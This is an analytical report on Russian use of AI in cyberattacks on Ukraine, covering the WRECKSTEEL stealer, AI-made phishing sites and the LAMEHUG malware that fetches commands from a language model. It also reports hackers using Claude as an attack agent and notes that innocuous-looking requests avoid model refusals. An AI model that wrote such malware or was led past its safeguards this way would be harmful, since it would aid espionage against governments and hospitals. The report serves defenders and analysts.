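# Russian AI-assisted cyberattacks on Ukraine and Ukraine's defences

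## What CEPA claimed, and who attacks and defends Ukraine's networks

Russian state hackers have been breaking into Ukrainian computer networks since at least 2014, mostly to spy and sometimes to cut off electricity or telephone service. Since about 2024 they have used artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work. On 23 October 2026 the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, published a commentary, *Ukraine Combats AI Cyberattacks* (Ilves and Rogers, 2026), which argues that Russian attacks using AI are multiplying and that the United States and Europe should learn from how Ukraine defends itself.

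Ilves and Rogers wrote an opinionated article of fewer than a thousand words, not a study. It appeared in Bandwidth, CEPA's online journal on technology policy, and links to only two documents. One is an EU regulation, and the other comes from the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection (SSSCIP), the Ukrainian agency responsible for protecting state networks. Readers have to take Ilves and Rogers at their word for most of what they write about Russian hackers, so it matters who the two are.

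Ieva Ilves led the work on Latvia's first national cybersecurity strategy and later advised the country's president. She now advises Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation and WithSecure, a Finnish cybersecurity company, according to her CEPA biography, *Ieva Ilves*. Her work for the ministry covers cybersecurity policy and international cooperation, according to the Warsaw Security Forum's *Ieva Ilves*, and a note at the foot of the article discloses her work for Ukraine. Michael Rogers is almost certainly the retired American admiral who ran both the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command for more than four years, according to IT Arena's *Adm Michael S. Rogers*. The byline gives no rank, but Admiral Rogers and Ilves co-chaired a closed discussion in Munich in February 2026, with CEPA as a co-host, and Trusted Future's summary of that meeting, *Less Talk, More Security* (2026),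 contains an early form of the article's argument.

Both authors have worked in the field. Ilves also advises one of the institutions whose work she recommends, and she had already held up Ukraine as an example for Europe in *Tech Resilience* in October 2024. Her praise of Ukraine's defences needs support from people with less of a stake in them.

### The claims

The article's boldest claim is about AI agents. An agent is a language model, an AI system that writes text and code in response to instructions, connected to tools that let it carry out a series of actions. Ilves and Rogers write that once hackers from the FSB security service or the Russian General Staff are inside a Ukrainian network, AI agents "move on their own from machine to machine" and report to human operators, who decide whether to steal data, plant malware or shut the service down. Ilves and Rogers name no incident in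 which this happened and give no source for the claim.

They also write that AI is behind a 2,500% increase in low-severity attacks in the first half of 2026, compared with a year earlier. This time they link to a source, the SSSCIP document, but an incident count is poor evidence of what caused the increase.

On the Ukrainian side, the article describes paid bug hunters who scan government networks with AI, and other AI tools that separate real threats from the scans' false alarms. Ilves and Rogers add that small specialised models let a few engineers protect large units of soldiers. They call this defence bottom-up and the American one top-down. After the invasion of February 2022, thousands of IT specialists volunteered, and an informal community of professionals used chat groups and personal contacts to match them to tasks by skill. The line under the headline presents all this as a model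 for the West, but Ilves and Rogers concede that volunteers get tired and leave, and that the official coordinating bodies are still slower than the informal networks. They want the United States and Europe to copy the working habits, with joint operations centres and regular exercises, more than the volunteering.

Officials in Kyiv made similar statements that month. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia escalates AI-powered cyberattacks on Ukraine's public and private sectors* (2026) reports that Oksana Ferchuk, the minister of digital transformation, said AI tools had made Russian attacks faster to prepare and carry out. On the day the article appeared, Prime Minister Sergiy Koretskyi warned of a rise in AI-aided attacks on state systems and businesses and said key agencies could already use AI to repel attacks, according to Reuters' *Russia steps up attacks on Ukraine's digital infrastructure, Kyiv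 says*. Dutch military intelligence had concluded in its report for 2025 that AI lets Russia partly automate its operations and so attack more European targets at once, according to LB.ua's *Розвідка Нідерландів* (2026).

In these reports, neither the ministers nor the Dutch service gave a figure for the change. Ferchuk also heads the ministry that Ilves advises. More attacks need not mean more damage. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine readies cyber strategy on AI threats* reports that Ihor Klymenko, secretary of the National Security and Defense Council, agreed that Russia is using AI more but said critical incidents had fallen by more than 98% since 2022.

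### The attackers

Three Russian services are behind the best-known hacking groups. One is the GRU, the military intelligence service, which is part of the General Staff. This is why Ilves and Rogers refer to the General Staff. The GRU's group APT28 mainly steals information, while its group Sandworm is known for destroying systems. RBC-Ukraine's *Атаки на ТЦК, енергетику та iPhone* (2026) summarises a report on the first half of 2026 by CERT-UA, Ukraine's national team for responding to cyber incidents. According to the report, APT28 was exploiting flaws in Microsoft Office and email programs within days of their discovery, and Sandworm was trying to get into energy, water and gas facilities through the network equipment on their sites.

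The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, also spies on Ukraine. Its most persistent group there is Gamaredon. In 2021, Ukraine's security service identified the group's members as FSB officers in occupied Crimea. The SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, spies on governments and diplomats, and Western governments attribute the group Midnight Blizzard to it. Ilves and Rogers leave out the SVR, even though the fullest public account of Russian hackers handing work to an AI system concerns a group linked to Midnight Blizzard.

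For most attacks on Ukraine, though, investigators recognise a pattern before they can identify the organisation responsible. CERT-UA therefore sorts attacks into threat clusters, each with a UAC number. APT28 is UAC-0001 and Gamaredon is UAC-0010. Dmytro Pakholchenko, who heads cyber protection at SSSCIP, explained the system in an interview with the news agency Interfax-Ukraine, *В Україні за 9 міс.-2026р кількість опрацьованих CERT-UA кіберінцидентів зросла на 22,4%* (Дорош, 2026). Analysts group attacks that share tools, methods of breaking in or servers, because the overlap suggests the same culprit. Gamaredon's cluster was among the four most active between January and September 2026.

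In *Head of SSSCIP*, an interview published by the Estonian Information System Authority in February 2026, SSSCIP's head, Brigadier General Oleksandr Potii, said his agency had begun tracking about 20 new clusters in 2025. He thought Russia was recruiting more people for attacks and often using quantity to make up for a lack of quality. An old group with new tools can also be counted as a new cluster, so the number of new groups may be lower.

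### What they did before AI

On 23 December 2015, attackers who had got into three regional power companies by email months earlier took over the operators' controls and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. In December 2016, malware that could send commands directly to substation equipment blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware reached its first victims through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and spread by itself through their networks. It was disguised as ransomware that would restore data for a fee, but it made the data unrecoverable. It also crippled foreign companies, including the shipping firm Maersk, and the White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six GRU officers over these attacks. Ilves and Rogers write that "more than a decade"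 of attacks on the power grid had hardened Ukraine's defences by February 2022, although the first known blackout from such an attack had occurred just over six years earlier.

About an hour before the invasion on 24 February 2022, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems of the satellite internet company Viasat in Ukraine and across Europe, and thousands of German wind turbines lost their remote connection. In December 2023 Sandworm wrecked much of the core network of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, with some 24 million subscribers. Greg Rattray, an American security specialist, recounts in ThreatBeat's *Ukraine's cyber defense shows why resilience may matter more than prevention* that he expected the company to be down for weeks, but it was back online in two days. Full service took about a week. Investigators have not reported that AI was used in any of these attacks,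 and all but the Kyivstar attack came before ChatGPT existed. In December 2024 an attack on state registers left Ukrainians unable to sell a car or register a marriage online for some weeks. Potii puts the March 2025 attack on Ukrainian Railways in the same class. The Estonian Information System Authority's *War in Ukraine’s cyberspace*, by contrast, counts 2025 as the first year since the invasion without a cyberattack that had a major effect on society. This may be because the railway attack took down online ticket sales but did not stop the trains.

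### The defenders

SSSCIP is the centre of the state's defence. Potii told Дорош and Кошовий, in *Держспецзв’язку бачить себе національним ядром цифрової оборони*, that it is a uniformed service with a legal ceiling of 7,500 staff, or about 11,000 people with its subordinate enterprises. It runs secure communications for the government and the military command, sets rules for protecting state information, and since 2022 has coordinated the protection of critical infrastructure such as power stations. Potii said that his service could not guard all these sites itself and that their owners are responsible for protecting them. CERT-UA, which works under SSSCIP, investigates incidents and warns others about them. The State Cyber Protection Centre, also under SSSCIP, runs monitoring sensors in government networks and keeps its own incident count.

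The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) runs a national cyber centre and regional ones to counter espionage, terrorism and sabotage, according to the SBU's *Cyber Security Situation Centre*. The cyberpolice, a branch of the National Police, handle ordinary cybercrime. The Ministry of Digital Transformation makes policy for digital services and civilian telecommunications. A state enterprise linked to the ministry runs Diia, the app through which Ukrainians use government services, and has its own security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches networks continuously and responds to alerts. The cybersecurity law, in the translation on the Cyber Policy Portal, requires the Ministry of Defence and the General Staff to prepare the country to repel "military aggression in cyberspace". Military units also have engineers who protect the units' phones, computers and battlefield software.

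The National Cybersecurity Coordination Centre, at the National Security and Defense Council, sits above them all. According to DCAF's *Cyber Security Governance in Ukraine*, Ukraine set up the centre in 2016, the same year it adopted its first cybersecurity strategy in response to large attacks on infrastructure.

On paper, Ukraine's system looks about as top-down as the American one, with a lead agency, a coordinating centre and a law that divides up the work. Ilves and Rogers use "bottom-up" to describe how people inside and around these bodies deal with one another. CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, found support for this view when it surveyed and interviewed 39 people from 21 Ukrainian organisations in 2025. Many of them described personal contacts as faster than official channels in an emergency, and they reached one another mostly by Signal, WhatsApp or in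 person. CCDCOE's *Ukraine's Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026) also treats this reliance on personal contacts as a weakness, because it can collapse when people change jobs. The sample is small, as CCDCOE acknowledges, but it includes officials, soldiers, companies and civil society groups.

### How an intrusion works

In a hypothetical attack, hackers target a water company in a Ukrainian town because it supplies a nearby garrison. They learn who works there from its website and social media. An accountant then receives an email that appears to come from the regional administration, with a document about new tariffs attached. This is phishing, the use of a message to trick someone into giving up a password or running a harmful file. When she opens the document, it installs malware that connects to a server the attackers control to receive commands. The attackers can then read her files and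 run programs on her computer from another country.

Her computer holds little that they want, but an administrator once used it to fix a fault and left a password behind. The attackers use that password to get into the company's file server, and from there into the computer engineers use to watch the pumps. Spreading from the first machine to others in the same network is called lateral movement. It can take minutes or months, and much of it is finding out which machines are there, who may log in to them, and which of them matter. Finally, the attackers copy the company's records and plans, erase its computers, or interfere with the pumps.

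Real attacks vary from this, especially at the start. Potii says that attackers now often deceive the victim for days before sending the harmful file, and that some exploit flaws that require no click. Attackers also increasingly use web pages that show a false warning about the visitor's computer to persuade her to run the harmful command herself.

Each step of an attack gives the defenders a chance to notice it. In February 2025 SSSCIP found a Sandworm campaign that began with infected email attachments. By analysing the emails, its specialists found similar activity against more than 20 logistics companies and 25 developers of industrial control systems in Ukraine, and according to Potii they stopped the attack before it succeeded. Defenders need time to do this, and AI most plausibly helps attackers by making them faster.

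### Three ways for AI to enter

Attackers can use a language model before an attack begins, to write an email to an accountant in faultless Ukrainian, design a copy of a regional administration's website, or write malware code. The attack then runs as it would have without AI. This lets one person prepare many more attacks, and a less skilled person prepare a passable one. It is also the hardest use of AI to prove, since a well-written email looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. Interfax-Ukraine's *CERT-UA sees signs of possible AI use by cybercriminals in Jan-Sept 2026* (2026) reports that CERT-UA saw signs of AI in phishing messages, fake web pages and program code, but Pakholchenko cautioned that such signs do not "conclusively establish" its use. SSSCIP keeps no separate count of incidents involving AI, so Pakholchenko's statement that attackers use it much more often than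 in 2025 is a judgement based on his specialists' daily work.

Malware can also query a language model during an attack. In the water company example, the program on the accountant's computer would send a model a request in ordinary language over the internet, then run the commands it received. Antivirus software inspecting the file would not find the harmful commands, because they are not in it. But the malware needs a connection to the model, and it usually contains its requests, which investigators can read. This makes the use of AI much easier to prove than in the case of an AI-written email. The known Russian example is LAMEHUG, which CERT-UA tied to APT28 in 2025.

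As an agent, AI carries out stages of the operation itself. The attackers tell it to find a way from the accountant's computer to the pumps. It lists the machines in the network, reads the result, picks one, tries the password, and if that fails, tries something else, without a person typing each command. The company that runs the model holds much of the evidence for this, because its records contain the attackers' requests and the agent's actions. If the attackers run a freely available model on their own computers, there is no such company, and investigators have to infer the agent's involvement from traces in the victim's network. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, had such records. Hackers linked to Midnight Blizzard used Claude at almost every stage of their attacks between December 2025 and August 2026, according to Kravchenko (2026), in *Anthropic exposed Russian cyberspies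 who used its AI to attack Ukraine*.

The three uses appeared roughly in this order. Potii recalls that in 2024 attackers used AI mainly for phishing messages, and that in 2025 his agency saw malware written with AI and malware that uses AI while it runs. The campaign that used Claude began at the end of 2025. The older uses continued, and one operation can combine all three.

Ilves and Rogers's claim about agents that move from machine to machine concerns the last and most demanding use. To confirm it, the evidence would have to show a model inside a Ukrainian network choosing where to go next and acting on that choice before any person had approved it. Malware that spreads on its own would not be enough, because NotPetya did that in 2017 by following fixed rules. A hacker who asks a chatbot for advice at every step would not be enough either.

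## WRECKSTEEL and AI-written phishing

In early April 2025 CERT-UA warned of new malware it called WRECKSTEEL. Attackers had used it at least three times in March against Ukrainian government agencies and critical infrastructure, according to Antoniuk's *Hackers hit Ukrainian state agencies, critical infrastructure with new ‘Wrecksteel’ malware*. CERT-UA's report on the first half of 2025, published that October, raised the suspicion that AI had helped to write the malware.

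WRECKSTEEL is a stealer, malware that collects files or passwords and sends them to the attacker. Its later version is written in PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows. Administrators use PowerShell for routine jobs such as copying files or managing accounts, and attackers like it because it is already on the victim's computer. WRECKSTEEL searches the computer for a fixed list of file types, including text documents, PDFs, images and presentations. It takes screenshots and uploads the files and screenshots to the attackers' server.

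The attackers sent their emails from accounts they had broken into, with links to public file-sharing services such as Google Drive. In one case, they claimed that a government agency was about to cut salaries and offered a list of the employees affected. Anyone who followed the link downloaded a small script that fetched and ran the stealer (The Hacker News, 2025).

CERT-UA tracks the attackers as UAC-0219. It first noticed them in the first half of 2025 but found signs that they had been active since the previous autumn. *Russian Cyber Operations* (2025), the SSSCIP report that raised the matter of AI, describes their aim as spying on Ukraine's defence forces. In April, CERT-UA had not said which country was behind the attacks. Antoniuk noted that most phishing of this kind against the Ukrainian government comes from Russia, and SSSCIP evidently considered the attackers Russian, since it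 included them in a report on Russian operations. But it did not link them to a particular Russian service, whereas CERT-UA linked LAMEHUG to APT28.

### What CERT-UA said about AI

SSSCIP made a firmer claim about AI-written malware in the report's overview than in the passage on UAC-0219. In the overview, it wrote that hackers had gone beyond using AI for phishing messages and that some malware samples "show clear signs of being generated with AI", but it did not say which samples. In the passage on UAC-0219, it wrote only that there was "reason to believe" AI had generated the PowerShell scripts. The Ukrainian original has the same difference in wording, so it did not come from the translation.

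The "clear signs" may describe WRECKSTEEL, the only malware that SSSCIP named in connection with AI, but SSSCIP did not say so. It also did not explain what the signs were, so outside specialists have nothing to check. The Record's *Russian hackers turn to AI as old tactics fail, Ukrainian CERT says* (2025) reported only that researchers "believe" the attackers used AI. By February 2026, the Estonian Information System Authority was treating "traces of AI-generated code" in WRECKSTEEL as established.

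SSSCIP suspects AI use only in UAC-0219's later PowerShell scripts. The group's first tools included a stealer in VBScript, an older Windows scripting language, and an ordinary image program called IrfanView. If the suspicion is right, a model helped the group rewrite a tool it already had, which people can do without much trouble. Another cluster, UAC-0218, has a similar stealer in both languages, and SSSCIP did not suggest that AI was involved.

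Unlike LAMEHUG, WRECKSTEEL does not contact a language model while it runs. It works through its list in the same way on every computer. WRECKSTEEL supports Ilves and Rogers's modest claim that attackers prepare some of their material with AI, but has no bearing on their claim about agents moving through networks.

### How analysts recognise machine-written code

Most programs are converted from the text the programmer wrote into processor instructions before anyone runs them. This strips out the comments and usually many of the names the programmer chose. Scripts skip this step, so investigators who recover one can often read it as its author left it. This is a large part of why they suspect AI more readily in scripts than in other malware.

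Language models tend to put a comment above each step of their code, even where the command is obvious, and to choose long descriptive names. They also add error checks that a hurried attacker would leave out. The comments are the most suspicious sign, because someone writing malware has little reason to explain it to whoever finds it. Occasionally an attacker forgets to remove more obvious evidence, such as a sentence addressed to the person who asked for the code.

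None of this proves that a model wrote the code. Models learned this style from people, mainly from public code and programming lessons, and attackers copy from the same places. In the report that discusses WRECKSTEEL, SSSCIP describes a cluster, UAC-0226, that took a remote-control program from a public page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Code written for strangers to read may well be tidy and full of comments, so an analyst who found it on a victim's computer without knowing its source could easily mistake it for a model's work.

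Analysts can also miss AI-written code. An attacker can delete the comments and shorten the variable names in a minute, ask the model for a terser style, or scramble the script with an obfuscation tool. The cases that investigators notice are therefore likely to come from careless attackers and to involve scripts. There may be much more AI-written malware in Ukraine than CERT-UA has identified, even if some of its identifications are wrong.

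Often a person and an AI model have both worked on the same file. In March 2026 attackers put up a fake CERT-UA website, and the real CERT-UA judged that they had probably made it with AI. Its code also contained a comment in Russian, "With Love, CYBER SERP", according to The Hacker News (2026). Presumably a member of the group that calls itself Cyber Serp added it by hand. Pakholchenko told Interfax-Ukraine that confirming the use of AI takes further technical analysis.

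### Better Ukrainian and local lures

Phishing messages from Russian speakers used to be easier to spot because they could contain Russian turns of phrase or the wrong name for a Ukrainian office. Language models make few such mistakes, and Pakholchenko said that attackers can now produce convincing text in any language. This probably helps criminals and amateurs most. Russian intelligence services can find people who know Ukrainian, so for them the main gain is that one person can prepare more different messages.

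In the second half of 2025, the cluster UAC-0232 targeted one Ukrainian region at a time. It built a web page imitating the regional administration's site, then emailed state institutions in that region a link to a supposed list of bomb shelters. The download contained malware that stole data and could carry out commands. SSSCIP's report on those six months, *Cyber Threats*, describes the campaign without mentioning AI. A person could have done all of it by hand, but would have had to make a new page and email for each region.

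CERT-UA reported that in the first half of 2026 attackers used AI to generate web pages and automatically adapt their phishing to particular regions and themes, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary. CERT-UA thought this helped them spread a method quickly once they had one. UNN's *Hackers’ cyberattacks on Ukrainians have focused on four areas* (2026) reports that in the same period attackers copied the websites of CERT-UA, the parliament's document system and Brave1, a defence technology platform. The copies offered visitors a "security update" that gave the attackers control of the computer. UNN does not say how many of these copies involved AI.

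In March and April 2026, UAC-0247, a cluster of unknown origin, used a similar trick on clinics, emergency hospitals and local authorities, sending them offers of humanitarian aid. Its malware took data from web browsers and WhatsApp, according to The Hacker News (2026). Some of the links in the messages led to genuine websites that the attackers had tampered with. Others led to sites for non-existent organisations, which The Record says the attackers "potentially" generated with AI. With a fake charity site, the attackers did not need a real website with a security flaw, and AI makes fake sites easier to create.

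The group behind the fake CERT-UA website sent emails on 26 and 27 March 2026 warning that Russia was preparing a huge cyberattack. The emails urged people to install a supposedly protective program that let the attackers control their computers remotely. The targets included state bodies, medical centres, banks and software companies. Although the site looked right, CERT-UA found only a few infected devices, all personal devices belonging to staff of educational institutions.

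The attackers claimed on Telegram to have emailed a million users of the email service Ukr.net and infected more than 200,000 devices, but CERT-UA did not confirm this, according to The Record's *Pro-Russian hackers pose as Ukraine's cyber agency to target government, businesses*. CERT-UA cannot see into most private computers, so it may have missed some infections, but it is unlikely to have missed 200,000.

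### The turn to phone calls

In late 2025, some of Russia's best hackers phoned their targets instead of emailing them. SSSCIP found that emails and chat messages with attachments were gradually becoming less effective because Ukrainians had become more careful. Attackers increasingly made first contact from Ukrainian mobile numbers and genuine accounts. They spoke fluent Ukrainian, made audio and video calls, and knew relevant things about the person or organisation they were calling. The change may be a sign that AI had not made phishing emails much more persuasive, since these hackers might then have been expected to send more of them.

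SSSCIP names two groups, APT28 and UAC-0190, that spoke to soldiers and officials before sending them a harmful file by messenger. It discusses UAC-0190, also known as Void Blizzard or Laundry Bear, among the hackers of the Russian intelligence services. In a large APT28 operation against soldiers and defence industry employees, the file was a spreadsheet that looked like official paperwork. SSSCIP does not suggest that the callers used synthetic voices.

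SSSCIP's figures give some support to its claim that users have learned to resist phishing, though the agency has an interest in reporting this. Between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, phishing rose from 19% to 27% of the incidents it recorded, while the share in which attackers took over an account stayed at about 5.5%. However, the share involving malware infections rose from 13% to 21%, and SSSCIP admitted that attackers' new ways of delivering malware were working. Infections then fell in the second half of 2025, even though attackers distributed slightly more malware.

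The calls are better evidence. A caller has to study each victim and spend time talking to him, and a service that could get the same result with an email would have no reason to do this extra work. APT28 had also been trying to avoid having to persuade victims at all. In the first half of 2025 SSSCIP linked it to most of the attacks that exploited flaws in email software, where the victim only had to open the message.

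Mass phishing continued. According to UNN, CERT-UA attributed 31% of incidents in the first half of 2026 to social engineering, which means tricking people through phishing or other deception. A mass phishing sender needs only one careless reader among thousands, and AI lowers his costs further. But APT28 may need to reach a particular officer, and more well-written emails will not help much if he has learned to distrust attachments.

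### What the attacker gains

By 2025 the Ukrainians could often block a server that controlled malware within a few hours of finding it. SSSCIP thinks this is why UAC-0219 adopted a tactic that SSSCIP calls "Steal & Go", in which the malware takes what it can and doesn't try to stay on the computer. A group that works this way needs a steady supply of short scripts, which language models are good at writing quickly. Rewriting a script may also help it get past antivirus software that looks for known files. SSSCIP doesn't estimate how much time the group saved by using AI.

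According to RBC-Ukraine, CERT-UA said that attackers needed less skill than before in the first half of 2026, at least for simple attacks, but that technically advanced operations paid for by the Russian and Belarusian services were growing at the same time. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) found that most of the AI use it identified worldwide in those months added to attackers' existing methods rather than replacing them.

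Attackers who use a model to write scripts and emails still have to do much of the work themselves. UAC-0219 had to break into real accounts to send its salary emails. A rewritten stealer still has to gather documents and send them out of the network, so defenders who watch for that behaviour can catch it even if the code has changed. A well-written email also won't reach its target if the mail server rejects it because of its sender or link. SSSCIP says that Ukrainian organisations' mail servers block a large share of harmful emails before anyone reads them. In late 2025, the cluster UAC-0246 avoided employers' filters by writing to people's personal accounts on I.UA, a Ukrainian email service.

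## LAMEHUG, the malware that asks a language model for commands

LAMEHUG is a stealer that gets its commands from a language model over the internet, unlike WRECKSTEEL, whose file already contains them. Ukrainian investigators found LAMEHUG a few months after WRECKSTEEL, and CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025) first described it publicly on 17 July 2025. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE, lists it as the first known malware to get its commands this way.

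### The emails and the attribution

On 10 July, CERT-UA received reports of emails to executive government bodies from a sender posing as a ministry official, according to The Hacker News (2025). SSSCIP's English summary of the CERT-UA notice, *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), says the emails came from a real account that the attackers had broken into, while The Hacker News refers to several such accounts. SSSCIP says the campaign targeted the security and defence sector, but it describes the recipients only as executive bodies, which include ministries and many other agencies.

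Each email carried a compressed archive named to look like a PDF. The archive contained an old type of file that Windows runs as a program. The attackers wrote LAMEHUG in the programming language Python and used a standard tool to package it so that it could run on computers without Python. CERT-UA found at least two more versions during the investigation, according to the Odessa Journal.

CERT-UA attributed the campaign to APT28 with "moderate confidence", a phrase analysts use when the evidence points to one culprit but doesn't rule out another. It didn't explain its reasoning, as the London law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025). Later accounts dropped the qualification, including MITRE ATT&CK's entry and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). MITRE compiles other people's findings, so its entry adds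 little. Google's attribution carries more weight because its team says it saw APT28 using the malware in June, before CERT-UA had received any reports, but Google doesn't give reasons for the attribution either.

### From a request to a stolen document

Google's team calls the malware PROMPTSTEAL. From its account and SSSCIP's, it is possible to follow what happens after an official opens the attachment.

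LAMEHUG contains requests written in ordinary language. One is for commands that collect information about the computer, and another is for commands that find and copy documents. The program sends these requests to Hugging Face, a company that runs AI models for customers over the internet. Customers identify themselves with an access key, a long password that a program can send automatically. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the attackers probably used stolen keys.

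LAMEHUG uses Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba trained to write computer code. Alibaba released it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The model returns a line of Windows commands, which LAMEHUG runs without checking. The commands record the computer's hardware, running programs and network connections. They also search the user's Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, including all subfolders, for Office files, PDFs and plain text files. LAMEHUG then sends what it has gathered to the attackers. SSSCIP says the attackers controlled the malware through legitimate websites they had hacked.

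At least one version poses as an image generator and guides the user through making pictures while it requests and runs commands in the background. An official who had just downloaded an AI image program would probably not be surprised to see it connect to an AI company.

The attackers decided in advance what to steal and where to look, and the model only translates their instructions into commands. In the published accounts, it does not receive the results or choose what to do next. If the accountant at the water company had opened LAMEHUG, the attackers would have received her documents and a description of her computer and its network. A person could have used that description to plan lateral movement, but LAMEHUG would not have tried to reach the file server or the pumps. LAMEHUG therefore does not support Ilves and Rogers's claim about agents that move from machine to machine.

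### What the attackers gained

Antivirus programs recognise much known malware by its signature, a distinctive piece of code or text found in earlier copies. In an ordinary stealer, the commands that search for documents can serve as a signature. LAMEHUG's file doesn't contain these commands, and the model may word them differently each time. TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* points out that this could help hackers stay on a computer when defenders look for specific snippets of code.

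Researchers had already demonstrated a stronger version of the idea. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) describes an experimental program from HYAS Labs that recorded a victim's keystrokes. It used ChatGPT to write functions while it ran and kept them only in memory, so the code never appeared in a file. LAMEHUG fetches only short commands, and the rest of the program stays the same from one victim to the next. Its requests to the language model also stay the same unless the attackers disguise them. Plain English requests are at least as distinctive as the commands they replace, so an analyst who has found one copy can search for others that contain the same sentences.

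The attackers seem to have noticed this weakness. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, newer samples communicated with the attackers differently and had additional obfuscation, which makes code harder to read or recognise. The attackers would have had less reason to add this older technique if fetching commands from a model had been enough to hide the malware.

Another possible advantage is that the model is unlikely to refuse. Commercial AI companies train their models to turn down requests for malware, but an administrator could have good reasons to list a computer's hardware or copy all its documents to another folder. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) makes this point about HONESTCUE, a different malware program, by an unknown author, that requests code from Google's Gemini model. The group thought HONESTCUE's request was unlikely to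 seem malicious to anyone who didn't know that malware had sent it.

Using a language model saved LAMEHUG's developers almost no work. Commands for listing hardware and copying files are among the simplest in Windows, and a competent programmer could write them in a few minutes. The technique would be more useful for handling things the attackers could not foresee, such as an unfamiliar program on the victim's computer. The malware would then have to send the model a description of what it had found.

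### What it cost them

A stealer with fixed commands needs a connection only to send out stolen data. LAMEHUG also has to reach Hugging Face before it can start, so the malware gets no commands if a ministry's network blocks the service. *Living Off the LLM* mentions the same dependence on a remote service as a limitation of the HYAS program.

The access key is another weak point. If Hugging Face or the key's rightful owner cancels it, every copy of the malware that relies on that key stops working, including copies that nobody has found. Attackers can plan for this. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android app that queries Gemini, can receive new keys from its operators after infecting a phone, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026).

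Network defenders can also see which computer contacted Hugging Face and when, although they normally cannot read the request because it is encrypted. Such contact would be unremarkable from a software developer's computer, but from one in a ministry's personnel department it would be a good reason to investigate.

The model may also get the commands wrong. An ordinary stealer's commands are the same on every computer, so its developer can test them once. A model can return a good command for one victim's computer and a faulty one for another's, and LAMEHUG runs either. The attackers may then receive no data and not know why.

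The attackers could have avoided some of these problems by running the model on their own server, since anyone may download it. No outside company could then have cut them off or kept records of their requests. But the malware would have had to contact an unknown server instead of a well-known service, and the attackers would have had to pay for the hardware and keep it running. Putting the model on the victim's computer would be harder still, because a model of this size takes up around 20 gigabytes even when compressed. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, a credential stealer called QUIETVAULT instead used AI tools that the victim had already installed. The group did not link QUIETVAULT to Russia.

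### Test or working weapon

SecuriTricks' *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (2025) summarises an August 2025 analysis that judged the attack to be a proof of concept, testing whether language models could be useful in state hacking. The simplicity of the requests supports this, as does the number of versions, which sent out the stolen data in different ways, although developers also change working malware. APT28 also did not need LAMEHUG to spy on the Ukrainian government. On 21 June 2025, less than a month before the LAMEHUG notice, CERT-UA had published a notice about APT28 attacking public authorities with other malware, BEARDSHELL and COVENANT.

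Google Threat Intelligence Group put more weight on APT28's use of the program against real targets, which it called its first observation of malware querying a language model in live operations. In the same report, it listed LAMEHUG as "observed in operations" and classified two other AI-assisted programs, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTLOCK, as experimental. PROMPTFLUX used Gemini to try to rewrite its own code, but the group judged it unable to break into a network or device in its current state. PROMPTLOCK was ransomware built as a demonstration.

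That label means only that hackers used the malware, not that it worked well. Neither Google's team nor SSSCIP's summary reports how many computers LAMEHUG infected or how many documents it stole, so it is impossible to say whether it collected anything that APT28 could not have obtained with its other tools.

The two views can be reconciled, because APT28 probably used LAMEHUG as an experiment on real victims. Sending it to ministries would have shown the developers whether antivirus programs reacted and whether government networks let its requests through, which they could not fully learn in a laboratory. If it worked, they also got the documents. Improvements in later samples suggest that they thought the idea was worth pursuing, at least for a while.

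Google Threat Intelligence Group's broader conclusions call for some caution. In November 2025 the group announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse", but in the same report it called malware of this kind "still nascent" and invited readers to request a demonstration of Google's security products. In February 2026 it wrote that it had not yet seen state hackers use AI to achieve "breakthrough capabilities" that would fundamentally change the threat.

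### Russian malware in Ukraine in 2026

No case of a Russian group using malware like LAMEHUG in Ukraine again in 2026 seems to have become public. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Команда CERT-UA за 9 міс.-2026 фіксувала ознаки можливого використання ШІ зловмисниками*, Pakholchenko discussed attackers' use of AI in the first nine months of the year without mentioning malware that queries a model. RBC-Ukraine's summary of CERT-UA's report on the first half of the year doesn't mention it either.

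This lack of reports is better evidence than it would be for AI-written phishing, because malware like LAMEHUG is easier to recognise. Investigators might still have missed a small operation, or found one and decided not to report it publicly.

APT28 also used other methods. In the first half of 2026 it exploited a flaw in Microsoft Office that was not yet publicly known, according to TrendAI Research's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026). TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, calls APT28 Pawn Storm. The report also describes a set of tools called PRISMEX, which hide the next part of the malware inside an ordinary-looking image, run the final part only in memory, and communicate through a legitimate encrypted cloud storage service. PRISMEX thus leaves antivirus programs little to match and hides its traffic among normal connections, much as LAMEHUG was meant to do, but TrendAI's description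 does not mention a language model.

Other Russia-linked hackers have used AI to write code before an attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group found AI-written filler code in two malicious programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, used against Ukrainian organisations. The filler makes the programs look more like harmless administrative scripts. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. CANFAIL contains comments identifying unused blocks of code, and the team believed the model wrote these comments. The filler is already in the file when it reaches the victim, so neither program needs a model to produce it during the attack.

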